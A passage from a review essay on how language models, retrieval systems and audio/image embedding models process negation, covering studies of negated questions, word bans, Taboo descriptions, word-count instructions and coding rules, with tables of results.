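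| How the answerer chooses | Correct without "not" | Correct with "not" | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the mammal | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Picks the mammal in half of the negated questions, and is otherwise right | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses whenever there is a "not" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Understands "not", but mixes up the two animals in half of the pairs | 50% | 50% | 0% |
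| Always picks the first option | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Four of the five answer half of the negated questions correctly, but only one of those four is matching. Counting repeated answers helps, but it cannot distinguish occasional matching from guessing when there are only two options. It can when answers are open-ended, because a guesser would rarely give the same answer twice.

An answerer can also attach the "not" to the wrong part of the question, and might take "What is not the colour of the clean shirt?" to be about the shirt that isn't clean. If both shirts are blue, they will answer "blue" with or without the "not", even if they have no matching bias.

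### From early benchmarks to measures of preference

Early studies mostly reported accuracy, which was poor. Allyson Ettinger showed in 2020 that BERT, an early language model, disregarded negation when filling in blanks, as Tan and Blanco (2026) note in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze argued the same year that models do not learn negation well enough from raw text alone. In 2023 Thinh Truong and colleagues tested GPT-3 and two related models on six benchmarks. The models were often insensitive to negation, and larger ones did no better or even worse, according to Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. Researchers call the second pattern inverse scaling, and only training models to follow instructions eased it. Researchers also studied how performance changes with model size using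 NeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with negation that Yuhui Zhang and colleagues released in 2023.

Such scores do not prove that the models were insensitive to negation, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They gave six open-weight models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the models' scores for two possible next words, such as "frog" and "mammal". The models favoured the right word in 92% to 97% of cases without the "not", but in only 45% to 58% with it, which is about what guessing would give.

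The researchers then compared how strongly each model preferred "frog" in the two versions. In 95% to 98% of pairs, the "not" shifted the preference in the right direction, which would be unlikely if the "not" had no effect on the models. But the shift was usually too small, so the models still preferred "frog".

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the wrong answers to attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. Some heads in the later layers promoted "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian". When the researchers disabled attention from a certain layer onwards, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%. They report the best layer for each model, so these figures are a little high. Earlier layers handled the negation correctly. They built a representation of "not gas" that favoured words like "solid", and to a lesser extent they suppressed "gas"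 itself.

Evans's revised theory of matching in people also includes a default answer and a correction, but the default comes first, whereas in these models the correction comes first and the shortcut then overrides it.

### Repeated answers in recent models

The largest recent test uses free answers. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six existing benchmarks: two on facts, two that require reasoning about supplied documents, and two about images. They made up to four negated versions of each question, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They then removed versions that were ungrammatical or ambiguous, or that changed the sense of the question, which left 105,048 pairs. Most of the rejected questions used "never", which can add a meaning about time.

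They counted a repeated answer only if the model had got the original question right. This rules out missing knowledge as an explanation, since a model that knows Madrid is the capital of Spain knows enough to avoid saying "Madrid". The table gives the share of these cases in which each model repeated its answer.

| Model | Originals right | Repeated: facts | Repeated: reasoning | Repeated: images | Repeated: average |
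|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 73% | 49% | 61% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 55% | 54% | 49% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 44% | 44% | 25% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 46% | 56% | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 72% | 71% | – | 71% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 56% | 52% | – | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 51% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 41% | 49% | 29% | 40% |

These rates are far too high for guessing. In Gemma, the one family with several sizes, the larger models repeated their answers less often, so there was no inverse scaling. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city in place of Madrid. However, Yoon and colleagues did not check whether the new answer was correct. If the original answer to "The occupation of this person is" was "footballer", answering "coach" to the "is not" version would count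 as a success even if the person had been both.

The questions are a weakness of the study because hardly anyone asks "What is by no means the capital of India?", and a model might reasonably treat the wording as a slip and give the answer the user seems to want. Yoon and colleagues compare the models with published accounts of how people process negation, but not with people answering the same questions. They also do not report how much reasoning the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did before answering, although the amount of reasoning made a large difference on the four-card task.

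Some of the repetition comes from each model's favourite answers to negated questions rather than from matching. A model whose favourite answer to "What is not the capital of ...?" is "Paris" will be right about Spain and wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, repetition was more common when the original answer was also the model's favourite. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 34% of the time in those cases and 53% of the time otherwise. A model with stock replies to "not" questions would make such errors without matching the words of the question, but stock replies would not explain why Gemma still repeated the original answer 47% of the time when it was not the favourite.

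The models also repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. We would expect the opposite from someone who works out which answer to exclude, because knowing the answer well should make it easier to avoid. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to how the models arrive at a new answer. Inside Gemma 3 12B, a "not" weakens the heads that retrieve the original answer, strengthens heads that promote answers of the same kind, and activates neurons that promote particular answers the model tends to give. The model never seems to use "Madrid" as the answer to exclude.

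When the model repeated itself, the same changes occurred but were smaller. One head's attention to the words that point to the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases and from 38% to 17% in failures. Amplifying the changes in 256 neurons corrected about 41% of a set of repeated answers. So the repetition is partly due to a correction that is too weak, which again differs from negation blindness. The link with confidence is less secure, because the researchers found no sign in any of four models that the heads they had identified supported the original answer more strongly in failures.

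The researchers then trained Gemma 3 12B to make larger corrections when it was more confident in its original answer. This raised the rate at which it changed its answer from 58% to 97% on one factual benchmark, and from 47% to 85% on five others it had not trained on, with almost no loss in general ability. A simpler method, training the model on examples of acceptable alternatives, worked less well. The model learned to rely on a few stock answers, and when the original answer was already its favourite, it changed its answer 19% of the time, down from 34%.

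### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The form of a negation can matter as much as its presence. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models short inferences with words like "probably" and asked whether a conclusion followed. Some questions were negated with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that ...?") and others with "not" ("Is it not correct that ...?"). The models got 52.3% right with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The gap was largest for some of the best models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% with the prefix to 18% with "not", and its share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%.

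Scores that far below 50% mean that the model was answering as if the question had been "Is it correct that ...?" Many people would do the same, because "Is it not correct that dogs are mammals?" usually invites agreement, which makes "yes" a sensible reply. Hasan and colleagues point out this ambiguity, and it makes the "not" questions a poor test of matching. It may not fully explain the low scores, because the models did much better (57%) on "Is it not probable that ...?", which can also sound like a request to agree.

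Yes-or-no questions have another drawback. A model that tends to say "yes" will often fail questions whose right answer is "no", whether or not they contain negation. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" was right and its accuracy on those where "no" was right. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a coin toss scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, and only ten did on the questions without negation. Much of the apparent trouble with "not" in such tests is a tendency to give one answer. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the models might do better in normal use.

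A "yes" to a negated question can be hard to score. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) examines replies to questions such as "Do you not agree with what X did?" Some replies that opened with "yes" went on to agree with what X did and others to disagree, and the same was true of "no". Hasan and colleagues scored the first word of each reply, which works for "Is it incorrect?" but is risky for "Is it not correct?"

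Tan and Blanco also compare prefixes and suffixes with separate words, but in the training data. They trained models on pairs of neighbouring Wikipedia sentences to predict from the first sentence whether the second would contain a negation. They trained some models only on affixal negation, which uses a prefix or suffix, as in "unhappy" or "careless", others only on single words such as "not", and others only on phrases such as "no longer". All the models then answered questions about passages that contained negation.

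Affixal negation helped most, raising the accuracy of BERT-large from 46.8% to 50.1%, compared with 48.3% for single words and 48.9% for phrases. But the affixal examples were also more varied, with 167 different forms against 36 for single words, and "not" alone made up 42% of the single-word examples. The result therefore doesn't show that models understand "unhappy" better than "not happy". Variety may explain the difference, although phrases helped more than single words despite having only 11 forms. All the models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

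### Following a stated meaning of "not"

Models can also go wrong because "not" has more than one reasonable meaning. Some rulebooks treat an unproven claim as false, as the presumption of innocence does, while others treat it as undecided. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply whichever meaning the prompt specifies.

The meanings differ when rules refer to each other in a loop. Suppose that e holds if f does not, and f holds if e does not. These rules have two consistent solutions, one where only e holds and one where only f does, so whether e holds depends on which meaning is used.

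| Meaning of the rules | Answer |
|---|---|
| Accept what is true in at least one consistent account | Yes |
| Accept only what is true in every consistent account | No |
| Allow a third value for claims that depend on such a loop | Undetermined |
| Treat e as false if every attempt to prove it fails | The search never ends |

Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules, used logic software to find the right answer under each meaning, and put the rules into English. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. An older reasoning model, o4-mini, did almost as well, but sometimes answered "false" when the right answer was "undetermined". Three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the meaning.

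Two of the three models scored around 80% when all four meanings of "not" led to the same answer, and much lower when the meanings led to different answers. So these two could often handle the word "not" but had trouble with an unfamiliar definition of it. All three models changed their answers in more than half of the cases when the researchers changed only the order of the rules. Both problems would lower a score on a negation benchmark, but neither is matching bias.

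Claude Sonnet 5 was tested in both this study and Yoon and colleagues' study. Here, it applied four technical definitions of "not" without a mistake, so it must be able to process negation. Yet it repeated its answer to about 40% of Yoon and colleagues' short negated questions. The two tasks differ in several ways. For example, Bao and colleagues' prompts spelled out what "not" meant, and the model worked through the rules in writing. Giving it Yoon and colleagues' questions with and without written reasoning would show how much the reasoning matters.

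### Why similarity search finds what it should leave out

Many systems that search images or sounds match descriptions to items instead of answering questions. An embedding model turns the description and each picture or recording into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The system then returns the items whose arrows point most nearly in the same direction as the description's. In principle, the model could point "without dogs" away from "dogs". But it learns from pictures and their captions, and people who caption a photo have little reason to list what isn't in it, so "without" almost never helps the model identify the right picture, although "dog" helps a lot.

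In *What "Not" to Detect*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) report that negation words make up about 0.08% of the words in LAION-400M, a widely used collection of captioned images. Over 28% of sentences in books contain a negation, according to figures that Tan and Blanco cite. One percentage counts words and the other counts sentences, but the gap is still large.

In 2025 Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues used a benchmark called NegBench to document image-text models' failure to handle negation. Kang and colleagues describe the failing as an affirmative bias, in which a model responds to nouns and misses the words that negate them. The detectors they studied, which draw boxes around whatever fits a description, treated "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard" as the same and gave little weight to the word "not".

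Their remedy merges "not" and the word after it into one unit, gives the "not" extra weight, and trains the detector on captions rich in negation. It raised scores by as much as 10.8 points on a test that penalises a detector for boxing the same dog as both "black dog" and "dog that is not black". On a second benchmark, it raised the score of a detector called Grounding DINO by 7.2 points on descriptions of what is absent and by 6.3 points on descriptions of what is present, so most of the gain on absence seems to be general improvement.

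The clearest measurements come from audio models. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, made pairs of recordings that differed only in one sound, such as a barking dog, which the second recording replaced with another sound of similar loudness. Using five versions of CLAP, a family of models that match audio with text, they calculated each description's similarity to the recording with the dog minus its similarity to the one without. The difference should be positive for "with a dog" and negative for "with no dog".

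It averaged +0.072 for the affirmative descriptions and +0.018 for the negated ones. The word "no" weakened the models' preference for the recording with the unwanted sound but did not reverse it. The two values also had a correlation of .76 across the 1,000 items, so a negated query acted like a weak affirmative one.

This happens because the text side of the models represents negated and affirmative descriptions similarly. Changing "with a dog" to "with no dog" moved the description's vector only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds with another, and by Kuan and Lee's measure, the two descriptions were as close as paraphrases would be.

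They also gave eight models, including the five versions of CLAP, multiple-choice questions with four descriptions of a recording. When the right description stated which sounds were present, the models chose it 41% to 85% of the time. When it correctly said that a sound was absent, they chose it 0.2% to 7.1% of the time. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Scores this far below chance are much better evidence of matching than scores near chance, because random errors and missing knowledge would move a model's score towards 25%, not below it. Suppose a recording has a barking dog and no speech. A system that matches will prefer "There is no barking", which is wrong but names a sound in the recording, to "There is no speech", which is right but names a sound that isn't there.

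The effect was smaller in an ordinary search. Kuan and Lee added a true statement about a missing sound, such as "with no human speech", to captions describing recordings. The share of searches that put the right recording first fell from 34% to 26% on one collection and from 16% to 14% on another. Part of the fall might come from the captions being longer. Adding harmless text of the same length would have tested this.

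A partial fix is to subtract some of the vector for "dog" from the vector for "with no dog". This raised the multiple-choice score of one model, WAVE, by 10 to 11 points, but it did little for the other models and hardly improved search. It also requires someone to identify the negated sound beforehand. Without the fix, WAVE got 0.9% and 5.3% of the negation questions right on the two collections, even though it is built on a large language model. A more capable language model is evidently not enough if the system still relies on a single comparison of vectors.

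### Document search

Each item in NevIR, a benchmark for document search, works like a minimal pair, with two queries and two documents. Each query fits a different document. Under the usual scoring, a system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking would succeed 25% of the time. A system that ignored the negation and put the same document first both times would score 0.

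*Reproducing NevIR* (2025) tested several kinds of system. The best were language models that ranked the candidate documents after reading them together with the query, rather than converting each text to a vector first. GPT-4o scored 70% and the reasoning model o3-mini 77%, while two 7-billion-parameter models scored 37% and 46% and a small Llama model did about as well as chance. Reading the texts together probably helps, but it isn't enough, and the top models were also much larger. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well score higher.

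Some of the remaining errors had causes other than negation. Some items also required knowledge of the world, such as what happens at formal events, and a model that lacks it can choose the wrong document even if it understands the "not". Versions of the items without the negation would show how many errors are of this kind, but NevIR does not include them.

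## Language models told what not to write

Most prohibitions have to name the unwanted thing, so a model that matches will produce what the user wanted to avoid. If someone asks for the capital of France and adds "do not use the word Paris", such a model will answer "Paris".

Failures like this support the broader claim that language models follow instructions shallowly, responding more to the words in an instruction than to its meaning. If so, "do not use the word Paris" works much like "use the word Paris". But a model could write the banned word for other reasons. Mentioning "Paris" may make the word more likely even if the model registers the ban, an effect known as priming. The ban may make "Paris" less likely, but not by enough to keep the model from writing it, because Paris is the obvious answer. Or the instruction may be so long or awkward that it would be just as hard to follow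 without the "not".

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how often the model writes the word when told not to, when the prompt doesn't mention it, and ideally when asked to write it.

| Explanation | Effect of the ban, compared with no mention | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Negation blindness | The word becomes much more common | A ban and a request have the same effect |
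| Priming | The word becomes more common | A neutral mention has a similar effect |
| Weak suppression | The word becomes less common but still appears | Most failures involve words that were very likely to begin with |
| Hard sentence | Depends on the wording | Awkward affirmative sentences fail too |

### Whether mentioning a word is enough

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) gives an early version of the priming argument, that naming a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the prompt says not to. The title refers to the idea that people told not to think of a pink elephant will think of one.

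Language models do have a general tendency that could produce this effect. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put a short piece of text in front of an unrelated question and measured how likely each word was to come next. In one example, the single word "Promotion" came before a question about the colour of mangoes. "Promotion" became a more probable answer, and so did other words that the researchers picked at random. They call this contextual entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses it as a difference:

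log P(word | context and question) − log P(word | question alone)

The hypothesis is that this difference is positive, on average, for every word in the context.

The increases can be large, from 10 to 100 times, but the words typically start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A word that starts at 1 in 100,000 and becomes 100 times as likely will still appear only once in 1,000 answers. A ban has to overcome entrainment, but these contexts contained no prohibitions, so the experiment didn't test whether bans usually do.

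Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that language models often fail to avoid a word they are told not to mention. They gave nine open models 5,000 prompts that introduced a topic, banned a word with "do not mention", and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The banned word was more probable soon after the ban, especially when the filler was about the same topic. But the main measure compares the word's probability after a given amount of filler with its probability after the longest fillers. A positive score may only mean that the effect of mentioning a word fades, which entrainment would predict with or without a "not". Some of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions. One of the newest, gpt-oss-20b, showed little or no rebound in the banned word's probability.

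*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) provides a better comparison. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe scenes, such as an arctic environment, with an instruction to include a concept, an instruction not to mention it, or neither. The model named the concept in 48.3% of descriptions when told to include it, in 10.0% when given neither instruction, and in none when told not to mention it. Blindness and priming both predict that the ban would raise the rate above 10.0%. However, the zero may not reflect the model's behavior, because the researchers say they excluded from their analyses of bans any text that named the concept. If they did this before counting, the result would always be zero.

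Descriptions written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than those written without a ban. The difference was the same size when the ban described the concept without naming it, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", so the name itself was not the cause. The researchers could also detect the concept in the model's internal activity while it obeyed the ban. This is hard to count as a failure, because a model has to keep track of what it must leave out.

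### Banning the obvious answer

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), the most detailed study of failed bans, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each of the 2,500 prompts called for a one-word answer. Some asked for a fact, some for the end of an idiom such as "spill the ___", and some for the missing word in a surreal sentence. A prompt was included only if a second model produced the intended word without seeing it.

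Rana first measured the probability, P₀, that Qwen would give the intended word without any ban. Rana then added "Do not use the word" followed by that word to the prompt, and Qwen answered each prompt 16 times, for 40,000 answers in total.

| Probability of the word without a ban (P₀) | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
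| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana summarises the trend with a logistic formula, which turns any value of P₀ into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

For a word with a P₀ of 0.9, the exponent is 2.95 − 2.48 = 0.47, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1.59), or about 39%. Without the ban, the model would write the word about 90% of the time, so the ban prevents more than half of those uses. The formula describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around them.

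The ban lowered the probability of likely words much more than that of unlikely ones. Rana reports the effect separately for failures, in which the model's preferred answer contained the banned word, and for successes, so the averages here weight the two groups by their number of prompts. In the top range of P₀, the ban lowered the word's probability by about 0.56 on average. In the bottom range, it made almost no difference on average, because a large rise in a few prompts cancelled out a small fall in the rest.

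There were 624 failures. In 40% of them, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but the word was still the preferred answer. In another 33%, the probability fell by 0.1 or less. In the remaining 27%, it rose, as priming predicts. It also rose in 13% of successes, which were three times as common as failures. The probability therefore rose in about 240 successes and 170 failures, so the model obeyed the ban in most of the cases where the probability rose.

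Selection also explains some of the evidence for priming. In the lowest range, where the word's probability started below 0.2, the ban raised it by 0.41 on average in failures. Rana argues that this rise does not follow from the definition of a failure, but failures in this range will nearly always show one, because a word that starts so low can rarely become the preferred answer unless something makes it more likely. The failures do show that naming a word can backfire, as it did in 62 of the 1,004 prompts in this range.

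Qwen gave more attention to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this measure did not distinguish failures from successes. The first version of the paper did not report how common such signs were among successes. Rana later corrected this and several technical errors, and reran all the experiments.

Weak suppression therefore explains more of these failures than priming does. Blindness to the negation is harder to rule out where the probability hardly changed, because if a word already has a probability of 0.95, misreading the ban as a request can barely raise it. Adding one prompt that asked for the word and another that mentioned it neutrally would have helped to distinguish blindness from priming and from ignoring the sentence.

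The task also makes the ban unusually hard to obey, because the model must answer a question with one word and the ban rules out the only good answer. If the question asks for the capital of France and "Paris" is banned, the model can obey only by giving a wrong answer such as "Lyon". Some violations may therefore come from the model putting the correct answer ahead of the ban, which would be a poor choice here but would not mean that it had missed the "not".

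### Where the ban takes effect inside the model

Qwen processes a prompt in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana estimated what the model would answer if it stopped after each one. Through layer 21, the banned word had almost no probability, with or without the ban. Its probability rose in the last six layers.

Without the ban, failures and successes in the top range of P₀ looked nearly identical, with final probabilities of 0.94 and 0.93 for the word. With the ban, the final probability was 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. In successes it climbed until about layer 25 and then fell, but in failures it kept climbing.

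Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information, and a feed-forward network, which processes it. In the final layer, the feed-forward network raised the banned word's raw score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by only 0.8 and 1.2. So failures and successes differed mainly in how strongly the feed-forward network promoted the banned word.

These measurements show where failures and successes differ, but not why. To test for the cause, Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts. Rana ran the model on each prompt with the ban, but after one chosen layer, replaced its internal state at the point of answering with the state from a run without the ban. If the answer changed, the original state must have carried some of the ban's effect.

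Replacing the state in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. When the model had avoided the banned word, replacing the state in later layers brought the word back and raised its probability by up to 0.38. When the model had written the banned word, the same replacement lowered its probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had made the word more likely.

The results for failures overstate how common priming was. Rana took equal numbers of prompts from each range of P₀, so the lowest range supplied a fifth of the failures in this test but only a tenth of all failures. The highest range supplied 70% of all failures, and there the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average. The figure of 0.38 is also weak evidence of where in the model the effect arises, because it comes from the final layer. The model has nothing left to compute after that layer, so replacing the state there produces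 the answer it would have given without the ban. It is more useful to know that the effect starts to appear around layers 18 to 20.

Studies of negated questions used different models and methods but also found corrections that were too weak. Rana's results come from one fairly small model that gave one-word answers. Larger models may handle bans in other layers or in other ways.

### Forbidden words in a game of Taboo

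A ban is easier to obey when there are good alternatives to write. In the party game Taboo, a player gets others to guess a target word by describing it without using five closely related words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) gave two models 194 cards from the Italian version. One prompt asked only for a description of the target. The other also listed the forbidden words and said not to use them or any word with the same root.

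This tests priming directly, because the first prompt never mentions the forbidden words. If naming them encouraged their use more than it prevented it, descriptions should have contained them more often when the prompt listed them.

| Model | Valid, words not listed | Valid, words listed | Used an exact forbidden word, not listed | Used an exact forbidden word, listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 52.1% | 2.6% |
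| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 45.9% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 55.2% | 16.0% |

Listing the banned words in the prompt made Gemma about 20 times less likely to use one. Gemma obeyed most of these bans, although the same model repeated its original answer to most of the negated questions in the study by Yoon and colleagues. A general inability to process "not" cannot explain both results. Putting "NOT" in capitals in the prompt may have helped.

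The result doesn't rule out some priming. Taboo cards forbid the words that people are most likely to use, and in Rana's experiment priming was most common with unlikely words. Priming might also have caused some of the remaining violations, but the Taboo experiment can't identify which ones. It does show that naming the words a model is inclined to use can help far more than it hurts.

Eight volunteers who described cards also broke the rules. On a shared set of cards, 91.2% of their descriptions were valid, the same as Gemma's score. The valid share was 82.1% when they spoke spontaneously and 97.5% when they wrote with time to think. Most of their mistakes involved related forms of a forbidden word.

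Reasoning seems to have helped gpt-oss-20b a great deal, but other differences between the two conditions may have contributed. To switch reasoning off, the researchers started the model's reply where the final answer normally begins, which is not how the model usually works. They also penalized repeated words only when reasoning was on. Software often applies such penalties to words in the prompt too, and the prompt listed the forbidden words. If that happened here, the penalty would have made those words less likely even without any reasoning.

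People guessed the target from 23% of the descriptions that models wrote after reading the list of forbidden words, and from 38% when software blocked those words as the model wrote. They guessed 85% to 95% of targets from other people's descriptions. Candussio and colleagues suggest that models given a list become too cautious and write descriptions with little information.

The researchers also tried to steer Gemma away from the forbidden words without naming them, by changing its internal activity. Gemma then produced valid descriptions for only 55.7% of the cards. This method differs from rewording the prompt, but the result shows that leaving the words unnamed does not by itself make them easier to avoid.

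### One word limit in several wordings

To find out whether "not" makes an instruction hard to follow, researchers need to change the wording but keep the demand the same. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, using a set of tests called WISE. They wrote 100 short tasks, each requiring a reply of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and gave them to thirteen models from seven companies. A program counted the words in each reply.

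The main analysis excludes two Gemini models because their replies were very short whatever the instruction. The other eleven models wrote the right number of words 49.5% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% when told "Do not use more or fewer than N words", and 28.9% when told "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Those figures alone would suggest that negative wording makes models less accurate.

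A second comparison, with nine of the models, added two affirmative sentences.

| Instruction | Replies of the right length | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% | – |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% | −6.7 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% | −21.1 |

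The third sentence contains no negation, yet it lowered scores almost as much as the one with "avoid". The plain prohibition "Do not use more or fewer than N words" lowered the same nine models' scores by about 11 points in the first comparison, which is less than the drop from the third sentence, an affirmative one with the number at the end. This is good evidence that a sentence's structure can matter as much as whether it is negative. It does not show which feature is responsible, because the sentences differ in length, word order and the position of the number.

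The results also differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.7% with the first sentence, 83.0% with "avoid", and 35.7% with the number at the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 49.3% to 5.0% with "avoid", and to 21.7% with the number at the end. GPT-5.5's score fell by 16 points with "avoid" but by less than two with the number at the end. A single explanation is unlikely to account for all of these results.

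Two of the negative sentences did little or no harm. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" scored 50.1%, and "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" scored 46.9%. These scores don't prove that the models handle double negatives well, because both sentences contain the phrase "exactly N words", and a model that picked up the phrase and ignored everything before it would also succeed. A shallow strategy can also lead to the right answer in the four-card task when the rule is "if A, then not 3".

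The prediction from negation blindness is clearer for "Do not use more or fewer than N words", because a model that ignores the "not" should write any length except N. But the models missed N by only one word on average, compared with 0.7 words for the positive instruction, so they seem to have been aiming at N. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", they missed by three words on average, and the errors went in both directions, which suggests confusion more than a consistent misreading.

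To check whether the unusual wording was simply unclear, five people read the positive instruction and five versions built on "avoid" or "no ... other than", and judged whether each required exactly N words. They said yes at least 90% of the time for every version. They agreed unanimously on both the positive instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but the models scored 12 points lower on the second. People can evidently understand the unusual wording, but the check was small and didn't test whether they would find it harder to follow while writing.

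#### When models avoid too much

Another WISE test required a given keyword to appear exactly once. Six models succeeded 77.4% of the time with the positive wording, 55.3% with a "do not" version, and 44.3% with an "avoid" version. Their errors were mostly omissions of the keyword, whereas priming would lead a model to use it too often. In a larger group that included one of the Gemini models, replies without the keyword rose from 23% with the positive wording to 59% with "avoid".

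These models seem to have responded to "avoid" by avoiding the keyword, even though the instruction asked for it once. This is a fairly clear case of shallow instruction following, but it is the reverse of matching, because the negative word had too much influence. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 70.3% to 9.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with "avoid" (91.0%) than with the positive wording (88.0%), so not all models make this mistake.

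For replies in JSON, a strict data format, the "avoid" wording scored highest on average, at 20.6% compared with 13.1% for the positive wording. That advantage comes almost entirely from GPT-4o mini, whose score rose from 7% to 55%. Most of the other models failed nearly every time with every wording.

### Rules that go against a model's habits

Bans on single words and exact lengths are convenient to study but differ from most instructions in professional use. Programmers who work with AI agents give them long lists of rules. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on such rules in 60 realistic coding tasks. The models broke rules that forbade something or set an upper limit 20.8% of the time, and rules that required something or set a lower limit 23.8% of the time.

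If "not" were a major obstacle, the prohibitions should have failed more often. This comparison is looser than the one in WISE, because a rule against creating temporary files and a rule requiring a test may differ in difficulty for many reasons besides negation. It still shows that models are not especially bad at following prohibitions as programmers write them.

Whether a rule opposed the model's default behaviour mattered more. The researchers identified such rules by running tasks without a given rule to see what models did by default, and by using their own judgement. All twelve models scored lower on these rules than they did overall, by 5.8 points on average. These rules account for about half of the verdicts, so models scored about 12 points lower on them than on the remaining rules. This agrees with Rana's finding that bans fail most often when they forbid what the model would have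 written anyway.

The exact figures are uncertain because another language model was used for about 87% of the verdicts, and its verdicts matched people's only 69% of the time in an earlier check. The gap was larger, at 13.1 points, among verdicts that could be checked by programs without a model, though those covered a different mix of rules.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller coding study. Models followed conventional rules at least 99% of the time, but broke rules that opposed their defaults 10% to 100% of the time, mostly in tasks about styling web pages. There was no detectable difference between telling the model not to use a tool in a full sentence and using a short tag with "NO" in it. Models sometimes stated a rule correctly in their plans and then broke it in the code. In those cases they had presumably processed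 the "not", so the failures must arise later.

### How to word a prohibition

Rana advises people not to name the banned word and suggests alternatives, such as "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but did not test them. The Taboo results suggest that always following this advice would be a mistake, because listing likely words prevented most of their uses. Describing the unwanted thing may work as well as naming it, since Ramnauth and Scassellati report no mentions under either kind of ban. Leaving a word out of the prompt makes the most sense when the model was unlikely to use it, because the ban then has little to prevent and naming the word occasionally backfires. Running the prompt a few times without the ban will show how likely the model is to use the word.

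It also helps to tell the model what to do instead. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested this on models playing people with particular traits, such as being frugal. The traits tended to affect answers they should not have. Of the 18 combinations of model, task and persona where this effect was substantial, a simple prohibition contained it in 5, and an instruction that supplied a default contained it in 14. A prohibition rules out one answer but leaves the model to find another, which is difficult when the forbidden answer is the most natural one. Supplying an alternative should therefore help most with obvious answers, which Rana found were only weakly suppressed, although nobody seems to have tried it on those prompts.

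Short, direct wording is the safest choice for exact requirements. In the WISE tests, "Answer using exactly N words" did better on average than any avoidance wording, and better than an affirmative sentence with the number at the end. Rewriting a negative sentence as a positive one may therefore not help if the new sentence is more roundabout. The best wording also varies between models, so people who depend on an instruction should try several versions on the model they use.

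When a violation would be serious, a program can search each reply for the banned word and request a new reply if the word appears. This works whether the cause is priming, weak suppression or an awkward sentence. Blocking the word while the model writes is stricter but can lead to a different failure. When Candussio and colleagues blocked the forbidden words for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, the model gave away the target word in 17.5% of its descriptions, compared with 3.1% when the prompt only listed the words to avoid.

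## Models asked whether someone should or should not act

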